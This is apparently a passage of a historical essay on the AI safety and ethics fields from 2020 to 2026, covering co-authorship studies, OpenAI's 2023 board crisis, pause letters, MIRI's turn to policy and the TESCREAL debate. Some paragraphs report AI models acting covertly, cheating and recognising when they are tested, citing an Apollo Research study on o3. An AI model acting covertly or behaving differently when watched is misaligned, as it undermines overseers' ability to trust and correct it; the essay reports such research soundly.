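Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on either subject among 102,329 from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed authors as safety, ethics or mixed according to the keywords in their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same class.

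Of those authors, 51% were in the mixed class, so the two camps were not sealed off from each other. The divide also looks smaller when compared with chance. The researchers could connect 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs within five co-authorship steps, against an expected 21.5% with randomly shuffled labels. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on very few people. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that dependence comes from the shape of the whole network, in which a few people write with many others, and only a little from the divide.

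Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how far AI ethics and AI safety papers engaged with each other's field. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety. The model placed 95.4% of them in a category they call disengagement. Of the other 163 papers, 72 mentioned both fields' concerns without really connecting them, 59 tried to bridge the fields, and 32 attacked the other field's framing. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to make such attacks.

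Most of these papers probably had no reason to discuss the other field, so disengagement doesn't necessarily mean refusal. A paper on a faster way to detect outliers, for example, does not need to discuss longtermism. The scores are also rough. The human checkers agreed only moderately with the model's scores at first, and agreement rose after they read the model's explanations and sometimes changed their minds.

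*What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 project by social science doctoral students, maps only the AI safety field. It covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were more central. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across their papers, yet they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often connected others. Most of them had changed jobs mid-career, a pattern that Christiano's career fits.

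The students chose the papers by hand, partly from LessWrong's favourites and a few reading lists, so the map shows which papers insiders consider important. Commenters pointed out that one training programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers. Such programmes recruit mentors from universities, and their students may list their university as their affiliation, which could make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed to check this and said they were studying the structure of collaboration, not influence.

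Influence often doesn't show up in author lists. A safety researcher who persuades a manager to delay a model will probably never write a paper with that manager about it. A company report with 50 authors, however, creates 1,225 links between pairs of people, some of whom may never have discussed its conclusions. Citations are no easier to interpret, since people also cite work they think is wrong. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left funding out of their analysis, though they acknowledged that it might be one of the main reasons for the hostility.

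### The ethics teams and the extinction statement

People who worked on AI ethics had also taken jobs inside companies. Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they and linguists at the University of Washington wrote a paper warning that large language models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudices from the web and produced fluent text that people would mistake for a sign of understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. She set conditions for complying and said she would arrange to leave if Google didn't meet them. In December Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her. Thousands of people inside and outside Google signed a protest. Google fired Mitchell two months later, saying that she had broken its rules on handling files.

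Gebru was criticising a technology that Google was already using and wanted to develop. There is no sign that her managers were more concerned about extinction, so the case is better evidence of commercial pressure than of competition between two kinds of risk. Safety researchers have faced commercial pressure too. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people took on.

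In 2023 the contrast between the two fields became more obvious. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March, though it kept another office for responsible AI, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had funded, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it.

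An idea that Extropians had discussed on an email list in 1996 now had the public support of the heads of three leading AI companies. Critics suspected that the executives wanted to advertise how powerful their products were. That explanation is unconvincing for some signers. Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence before he co-founded OpenAI, and Legg, who also signed, had been saying such things for even longer. Hinton, by contrast, changed his mind in 2023 after seeing how good the models had become, so the technology probably persuaded him more than the futurists did.

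Signing the statement also required little of the executives. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a letter in which it asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and none of the three executives signed it. Roytburg and Miller count broad support for this pause as common ground between the safety and ethics fields. But Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors publicly criticised the letter for focusing on imaginary powerful minds while companies exploited workers and took people's data.

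### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

Ahmed argues that speculative dangers have taken legislators' limited time away from problems for which people have already proposed solutions. Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue with Ahmed's study, told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how much room that left for other views. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) likewise argue in *AI going rogue?* that speculation about existential risk hinders the regulation of actual harms. Some prominent people do rank existential risk above those harms. Hinton, asked about Gebru's warnings, said that digital intelligence replacing people was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination" (quoted by Silva).

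Effective altruists originally chose AI safety partly because they thought everyone else was working on ethics. Ahmed recalls this argument from 80,000 Hours and thinks the situation has since reversed, but regulation doesn't fit that claim well. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans practices such as social scoring and regulates AI in hiring, credit and policing, while a smaller part deals with the most powerful general models. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered both discrimination and safety tests, so people concerned about either kind of risk lost ground to opponents of regulation when President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

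Silva's figures also complicate the claim that safety research crowded out ethics research. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025 and overtook ethics. But ethics also grew, from 318 papers to 1,213, and its share of all papers stayed between about 5% and 7%, though it fell to 4.2% at the machine learning and language conferences. Researchers did not abandon ethics, but a young researcher choosing a subject in 2025 had many more reasons to choose safety than one choosing in 2020.

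In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about different effects of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Such warnings are therefore unlikely to distract ordinary readers much from those harms. This does not refute Ahmed's argument, because a committee has a fixed number of hearings, whereas a reader can take on a new worry without dropping another.

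Crowding out is therefore most plausible where the agenda is limited, as at a summit or in a safety framework. Even there, the network may not be the main cause. Roytburg and Miller describe a common complaint from engineers that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into changes to a model, whereas a test of whether a model helps with bioweapons gives a result. Safety frameworks also mostly restrict models that a company has not yet built. Gebru's criticisms applied to what Google was already doing, and acting on them would have required it to give something up immediately.

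The fields share a good deal of technical work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both study how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, and how to learn people's values from their choices. A method for finding out why a model lied might also show why it rejected a job applicant. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go further and count any research that aims to prevent harm from AI as safety research. They think people should judge each effort on its merits, whether it deals with bias or an AI takeover. A company that took this view would still have to decide which danger to spend money on first, but it would need a better reason for leaving discrimination out of a framework than that another department handles it.

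## 2023 to 2026: Safety organisations and AI companies grow apart

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) won over AI researchers with an open letter that did not call for a slowdown. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published another letter, asking every laboratory to stop training more powerful models for at least six months.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered all the main developers. It said governments should impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit whether the companies followed them. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems. The institute quoted this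 and replied, "That point is now." Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already in use.

The letter had 27,565 signatories by 5 May. They included Jaan Tallinn, Stephen Omohundro, the heads of MIRI and CSER, and three DeepMind researchers. Elon Musk also signed, although he had just set up his own AI company, xAI. Many prominent signatories, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, had no known history with the futurists. FLI wrote the letter for a broad coalition. It asked about propaganda and lost jobs as well as machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and it cited both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the paper on language models that Timnit Gebru wrote at Google.

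Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. He called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Other critics thought a short pause would achieve nothing, since companies could keep buying chips and improving their methods, then catch up as soon as it ended. No major laboratory announced a pause.

### The week OpenAI's board fired Altman

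On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and said he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had been on the board of an effective altruist charity. Many observers concluded that people who feared AI had tried to stop its development. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned. Toner and McCauley left the board.

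Musk's lawsuit has since produced sworn testimony about the directors' reasons. According to *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and was waiting until most directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. In a 52-page memo to the three independent directors, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever testified that he did not check her accounts with the other people involved because it "didn't occur to" him.

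In one accusation, Sutskever had written that Altman lied to Murati about a colleague's opinion on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed review by OpenAI's safety board. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through that review.

Murati herself made similar complaints, testifying that Altman would tell one person one thing "and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. She had said earlier that the directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. *Helen Toner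 (ex-OpenAI board member)* also quotes her as saying that he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Altman denies being dishonest.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm found that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it.

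The testimony mostly supports this finding, and no evidence has emerged that the directors wanted to stop a particular model. But concerns about safety and candour overlap more than the summary implies. Directors can oversee safety only if the chief executive tells them what is happening, so directors who expect AI to become dangerous have an extra reason to care about candour. McCauley testified that she had doubted the board's oversight at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Still, directors who were not worried about extinction might also fire a chief executive they could not believe.

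Concern about AI played a clearer part after the firing. Executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. He disagreed with her at the time, but her answer follows from the Charter, which put humanity's interests above the company's.

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI, but the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever opposed the merger and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", especially Toner. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner replied publicly that she had not arranged the call with Anthropic and that he was wrong about the other directors' support.

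The crisis was the first real test of whether people from safety circles could govern an AI company, and they lost control of OpenAI in five days. Sutskever blamed haste and the directors' inexperience. The board had not prepared the staff and explained very little in public, so a better-organised board might have succeeded. But employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Altman later said that the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own (quoted in California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

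In 2024 OpenAI dissolved two teams that worked on the risks of more advanced AI. Rosie Campbell, a member of one of them, told the court that the company could hardly achieve its mission without such work. Sutskever left OpenAI that May and founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, though he testified that he left because he had "a big new vision".

Some formal oversight survived. When OpenAI reorganised its business in 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. The non-profit also keeps a safety committee with authority over how OpenAI develops and releases models, according to Delaware News (2025). The committee can stop a release, but if it tries to, it may face the same pressure from employees and investors that the board faced in 2023. McCauley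 said that the failure of OpenAI's internal governance in the 2023 crisis was a reason for stronger government regulation, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*.

### The accelerationists

A month before the firing, Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Extropians had tried to recruit him in 1996, when he was a young founder of Netscape, and by 2023 he ran one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms. The manifesto brought money and respectability to effective accelerationism, a movement with a name that parodies effective altruism. It had started on Twitter in 2022, and its supporters wanted to develop AI as fast as possible.

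Andreessen writes in the manifesto that more technology can solve any material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology". In the 1990s Max More's "Extropian Principles" had called for "the removal of political, cultural, biological, and psychological limits" on what people could become. Both writers treat every limit as something to overcome and trust markets to coordinate the effort. But More wrote about individuals, who would have to change their own bodies and minds, while Andreessen wrote mainly about economic growth. More also warned other Extropians about superintelligence in 1996, whereas Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign to demoralise society.

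The resemblance does not prove that Andreessen got his views from the Extropians, because he and More may have read the same books. Andreessen's list of "patron saints" includes Hayek, Nietzsche and one of Ayn Rand's heroes, whose ideas had also shaped More's politics. The list also includes Kurzweil, but not More.

The accelerationists and the safety movement each kept part of the Extropians' debate. Andreessen shares the trust in spontaneous order behind Hanson's argument that competing AIs would restrain one another. Yudkowsky and Bostrom kept the fear that one machine would get too far ahead for the others to restrain it. Andreessen also wrote that slowing AI leads to deaths it could have prevented, and that such deaths are "a form of murder". Goertzel had similarly told cautious readers in 2010 that they were killing his grandmother.

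*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the manifesto with one text by MIRI and one by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. It argues that all three camps make AI's path look predetermined, which leaves governments with fewer options. This argument fits Andreessen better than MIRI. MIRI expects disaster if companies continue, but it wants governments to build an "off switch", which makes sense only if people can choose to stop.

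The split reached politics in 2024, when Andreessen's firm and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic AI risks. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The following year, Andreessen's firm was an early backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and opposed strict state laws on AI. Another early backer was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had helped found OpenAI with safety as a stated aim.

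### FHI closes and MIRI turns to politics

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy closed the Future of Humanity Institute, the subject's oldest academic home, on 16 April 2024, having stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. Bostrom called this "death by bureaucracy". His institute was used to moving quickly with private donations, and the faculty expected it to follow university procedures. The closure therefore had little to do with the quarrel over AI companies. In January 2023 Bostrom had apologised for a racist email he sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s. The email may have hurt the institute's standing, but the hiring freeze had begun more than two years before he apologised. Campos and Schiff point out that researchers and policymakers still use concepts that the institute and MIRI promoted, such as alignment.

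MIRI survived but changed its purpose. In 2017 it had started a large engineering effort to find new ways of aligning AI, but by the end of 2020 its director, Nate Soares, had written that the effort had "largely failed". According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, two further developments changed its leaders' minds. GPT-4 was more capable than some of them had expected, which made them think less time remained. The public and politicians also took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI's leaders had expected. The leaders still thought an international ban was unlikely, but they now thought technical research was even less likely to succeed in time.

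MIRI (2024) said its new aim was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. If governments would not do that yet, MIRI wanted them to prepare the laws and technical means to do it later. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the change. She thought MIRI was better at research than at campaigning and could achieve more by giving technical evidence to regulators and company decision-makers.

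In 2012, Muehlhauser argued that nobody could enforce a ban on AI research because it needed only "a few computers". The most capable models now need many more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published for MIRI in 2025, depends on that change. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks advanced chips and limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model. People could keep using existing AI that is safe.

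A limit on computing weakens as methods improve. If researchers needed only a third as much computing each year as the year before to reach a given level of ability, then after three years a training run of the permitted size would achieve what had once required 27 times as much. The treaty would therefore also ban some research. Compliance with such a ban is much harder to verify than the location of a chip, and if methods improved far enough, Muehlhauser's objection would apply again.

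MIRI's critics doubt that it has learned enough from the systems companies have built. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one reader quoted Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Collier observed that Yudkowsky had once expected little from neural networks, yet reached the same conclusion about them as about the hand-written programs he used to imagine. She thought training on human writing might give models some human values. A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on how AI was built. He said any system powerful enough to do what people want would be very hard to make safe, and one that nobody designed in detail would be even harder. He also pointed to deception and cheating in current models, which MIRI had predicted.

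The reply is consistent with what Yudkowsky has written since the early 2000s. But how likely extinction is, and whether a company could prevent it, must depend partly on how people build superintelligence. Another commenter agreed that superintelligence would be hard to make safe but thought this fell well short of showing that it would kill everyone.

### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. FLI's 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the new statement set conditions that might never be met. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic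 and Google DeepMind did not sign, although all three had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

Other safety organisations kept working with the companies because they needed access to the models. In 2025 Apollo Research, a safety lab in London, worked with OpenAI to train the company's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against secretly breaking instructions, which outsiders could not have done without OpenAI's help. In their tests, the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement and shows why MIRI has so little faith in this approach.

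In June 2026 Anthropic moved some way towards its critics, writing that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in MIRI's *Announcing*, 2026). MIRI responded by urging its supporters to ask politicians for an international halt. Under its stated position, Anthropic could still train models until others agreed to stop, which is consistent with its founding argument that a careful company should stay at the frontier.

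Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already challenged the companies publicly in June 2024 with an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They listed dangers from deeper inequality to human extinction, and wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They wanted the companies to accept open criticism and let staff report risks anonymously, but did not ask anyone to stop training models. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

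The campaign for a ban also reached Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders held a public forum on AI's "existential threat" in April 2026 and complained that his colleagues had never seriously discussed it. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

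The MIRI Technical Governance Team had welcomed an earlier Senate bill, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, that would make developers submit advanced AI for evaluation. The title of the Sanders bill included a word that Bostrom had helped to popularise, but there is no evidence that MIRI or FLI wrote the bill, and Sanders may have needed little persuasion to restrain large companies.

### The Extropians meet again

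On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky held an online debate with three old friends from the Extropians' list: More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, a designer and longtime leader of transhumanist organisations. Peter Voss, who had helped choose the term AGI, introduced the debate. Mindplex published an account of it by a transhumanist who openly sides against Yudkowsky.

More argued that everyone alive is already dying of old age and that AGI might save them, so failing to build it is also a deadly risk. Yudkowsky answered with the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it, and he would count it a success if humanity survived, even after a conventional war. The others preferred several imperfect safeguards that might each catch what the rest missed, along with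 defences such as vaccines against engineered diseases. Their approach works if the first serious failures are small enough to survive. Yudkowsky has doubted that they would be since the 1990s, when he first argued that takeoff would be sudden.

More's position has changed least. He wanted technology to defeat death when he started *Extropy* in 1988, and he still does. Yudkowsky still believes that superintelligence will decide humanity's future, but he has reversed most of his advice. In 2000 he was prepared to move his project abroad to escape American law, whereas he now wants the American and Chinese governments to stop such projects by force.

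Yudkowsky has also come close to a position he once opposed. In 1999 den Otter wanted to delay the Singularity until he could become superhuman himself, while Yudkowsky wanted to hurry. By 2024 Yudkowsky and Soares thought people should stop trying to align superintelligence, make some humans more intelligent first, perhaps by uploading their minds, and leave the problem to them. Den Otter was mostly worried about his own survival, whereas they were worried about everyone's. MIRI's leaders still say it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

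Bostrom did not take part in the debate, but he returned to the question of timing in a 2026 working paper. He considered only the interests of people who already exist. He had admitted in 2003 that this approach makes speed much more important. On that assumption, he found that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because most people will otherwise die from ageing or disease. In many of his models, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use. In 1998 he had told Yudkowsky that people should be willing to wait a year if doing so greatly improved their chances.

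## 2023 to 2026: The dispute over whether transhumanism caused the race to AGI

More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree about when people should build superintelligence, but all three would count it a great loss if nobody ever did. Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who left Google after the dispute over her paper on language models, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, think hopes like this explain why companies are trying to build AGI. In 2023 they began using the name TESCREAL for the seven outlooks they hold responsible, and in 2024 they published their full argument in *First Monday*. It has roughly five steps:

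1. Seven outlooks grew out of one another from the late 1980s onwards: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the belief that self-improving AI will soon bring the Singularity), cosmism (Goertzel's hope that people will merge with machines and spread through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.
2. The same people and donors appear in several of these groups, and they founded or funded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
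3. The outlooks descend from eugenics by way of transhumanism and have kept its prejudices.
4. Their followers expect AGI to bring either paradise or extinction.
5. These outlooks therefore drive the race to AGI, and the race harms people who already have little power.

Gebru and Torres based their argument on texts by leading figures, press investigations of money and organisations, and histories of eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper by Jaiswal (2025). They accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views, because their claim is about the people who chose AGI as a goal and funded it.

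A reader can accept some of these steps and reject others. Transhumanism could descend from eugenics without leading anyone to found a company, and AI systems could harm people even if their makers had never heard of transhumanism.

### The argument about eugenics

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock. Eugenicists encouraged people they considered fit to have more children and tried to stop others from having any. California ran a eugenic programme of forced sterilisation from 1909 to 1979. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. They date a second wave to the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of altering people within a single generation. Its supporters say they want free choice and reject the old prejudices, but Gebru and Torres doubt this.

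Julian Huxley is the most direct link between eugenics and transhumanism. Two years after he coined the word "transhumanism", he became president of the British Eugenics Society. But the Extropians seem to have taken more from cryonics, nanotechnology and Hayek than from Huxley.

The writings of the Extropians and their successors are better evidence. In 1996 leading members of the Extropian email list ranked races by intelligence, and others worried that the press might call the movement "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi", according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a guide to the Gebru and Torres paper. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk included the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until humanity became "less brainy but more fertile", though he noted that IQ scores had been rising. Later, a former effective altruist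 described an internal scoring system that took points off people with an IQ below 120. Legg and Voss also liked that the term AGI echoed the g factor, a concept from intelligence testing.

These examples show that some influential people in the network cared a great deal about IQ and that a few made racist claims, but not how common such views are at AI companies. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, asserts that racism, ableism and other prejudices "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI" as a result of its origins. Testing that claim would take a survey, ideally one that compared AGI laboratories with ordinary software companies.

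The origin of an idea is also weak evidence of what people now want to do with it. Galton helped invent correlation and regression, which machine learning researchers use routinely, and nobody infers from this that they want to control who has children. Eugenics isn't needed to explain why AI systems discriminate, either. Language models learn prejudices from web text, as Gebru herself had argued at Google, and a company whose staff all detested eugenics would have the same problem if it trained a model on the same text.

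The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* objects that anyone can discredit an idea by putting it in "an arbitrary set of things, many of which are bad". This is a valid objection to guilt by association, but the seven outlooks are not an arbitrary set. Yudkowsky went from the Extropians' mailing list to the Singularity Institute and then LessWrong, and Bostrom helped shape both transhumanism and longtermism.

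### Who belongs to the bundle

Torres's 2023 Truthdig essay *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* defines a TESCREAList both as a person who endorses most or all of the seven outlooks and as anyone "linked to more than one" of them. Under the looser definition, an effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and reads LessWrong might qualify without wanting a posthuman future.

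In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan agrees that the label can help outsiders. Marc Andreessen wants AI as soon as possible and Yudkowsky wants to stop its development, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligence should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in voting, free speech and equality before the law, and might reasonably want a name for what they share.

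Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist can be persuaded that AI is dangerous without accepting transhumanism. Karnofsky's 2016 case for funding AI safety, for example, did not require anyone to want posthumans. Brennan adds that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven outlooks.

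Brennan also thinks that Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction within 30 years will give it priority over climate change, and someone who does not expect this will put climate change first. Brennan concludes that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it", but that goes too far. A person who counts trillions of future lives has reason to spend far more on reducing a small risk of extinction than a person who counts only those alive today, even if they agree on the size of the risk. Brennan's stronger point is that large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people.

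The rest of the essay is largely about Torres's politics. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies and to disabled people who depend on machines. This is a serious problem for Torres's alternative, but it is irrelevant to what caused the race to AGI.

Torres later answered critics in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* and proposed a stricter test for who counts as a TESCREAList. The person must want people to create a new posthuman species, either by transforming themselves or by building AIs to replace them. Torres says this may differ from Gebru's view. The test excludes some effective altruists, which answers part of Brennan's objection, but Torres still says Brennan misunderstood the concept.

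Torres compares Yudkowsky with Gil Verdon, a leading effective accelerationist, to show that opponents can belong to one group. Verdon wants superintelligence quickly and would accept humans being replaced, as long as the machines were conscious. Yudkowsky wants to wait until people can give superintelligence values like their own. Torres considers this the only significant difference between them and attributes their hostility to "the narcissism of small differences".

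This difference matters a great deal in explaining the race, because one man wants laboratories to keep training models and the other wants governments to stop them. Knowing that both are TESCREALists helps predict that neither will support a permanent ban, but not which side either will take.

The stricter test also makes the causal claim harder to prove, because evidence that a founder or donor belonged to effective altruism is no longer enough. Torres writes that "nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist" but offers no survey. One commenter guessed that 5% to 10% of adults there were transhumanists, and fewer than 20% of employees at technology companies. Nobody has measured the share, and informed estimates differ widely. Torres also places Karnofsky in the group for saying that this century could be the most important in cosmic history. That statement is a forecast and doesn't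 express a wish for posthumans.

Torres concedes that it is "not entirely inaccurate" to see "TESCREAL" as a term of abuse, since Gebru and Torres coined it for people they regard as dangerous. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, the transhumanist who had urged his movement to stress safety, called the TESCREAL thesis a conspiracy theory. Torres replied that it describes where a worldview came from, and that Sennesh and Hughes had relied on a handful of social media posts because Gebru and Torres had not yet published anything about it. But the claim that this worldview drives the race to AGI is also causal, and that needs its own evidence.

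### The harms of an "everything machine"

Gebru and Torres's argument about harm does not depend on eugenics. They argue that engineers test a product against its intended job, but a system intended to do any job has no complete set of tests. Globaia gives the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 for tasks including summarising papers and solving mathematical problems. Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

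Companies can reply that they test for specific uses and dangers. This helps, although they can't test for uses they have not thought of.

Some of the other examples are weaker evidence against AGI in particular. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters, but companies have also paid social media moderators poorly. Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, is a more relevant example. Its chief technology officer said investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, even though large models performed poorly in those languages. If that account is right, the promise of general-purpose AI drew money away from a more useful specialised tool.

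Gebru and Torres also argue that companies use the language of safety to present themselves as humanity's protectors while releasing unsafe products. Gleiberman makes a similar argument about effective altruism. This criticism applies best to companies that both use the language of safety and release unsafe products, and hardly at all to MIRI, which wants them to stop.

### Other reasons to build AGI

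The evidence about motive is mostly what founders have said, bought and funded. Musk called a book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", and his company Neuralink aims to connect brains to AI. Altman put $180 million into a company that tries to extend life and joined the waiting list of another that aims to preserve brains for uploading. Both men probably have transhumanist hopes, but this doesn't establish that those hopes led them to found OpenAI, and the 2015 emails are mostly about Google.

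In the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, Torres describes the outlooks as the "root causes" of the race. In the reply to critics, Torres challenges sceptics to explain the race completely without mentioning all seven outlooks. They may well fail, but that would not settle the dispute, because a complete history includes causes that made no difference to the outcome. If two people offer a founder the same loan and she accepts the first offer, that lender belongs in the company's history, even though the company would have existed without him.

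One competing explanation is that AI researchers wanted general machine intelligence from the beginning. Gebru and Torres acknowledge the Dartmouth proposal of 1955 but point out that researchers avoided talking about such goals after decades of broken promises. The old ambition therefore does not by itself explain why the goal came back. Futurists were partly responsible for keeping it alive when it was bad for a researcher's reputation.

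The success of deep learning explains the timing of the surge in interest in AGI better than transhumanism does. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that over the past decade human-level AGI has ceased to be "far-fetched speculation". Their co-authors include Legg and Hutter, who took superintelligence seriously in the 2000s, when far fewer people did. If deep learning's results persuaded everyone else, interest should have jumped after the breakthroughs of 2012 and 2022, and it did. But DeepMind's founders and first backers committed themselves in 2010, before either breakthrough.

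The pursuit of profit explains the scale of the race to AGI. Even in the Truthdig essay, Torres writes that Microsoft and Google are "of course driven by the profit motive", though this is "only part of the picture". Belsunces Gonçalves cites Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023 and a funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. That round alone was about 300 times the total donations OpenAI had received. Few investors would provide such sums to further transhumanist goals such as creating digital descendants in other galaxies. In 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI partly by its ability to earn about $100 billion in profits.

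Commercial pressure also explains much of the hurry. In *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'* (Sample, 2026), Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, said that companies were desperate to win customers before they fully understood their products' flaws. But profit does not explain the earliest stage well, because DeepMind had no obvious product to sell in 2010.

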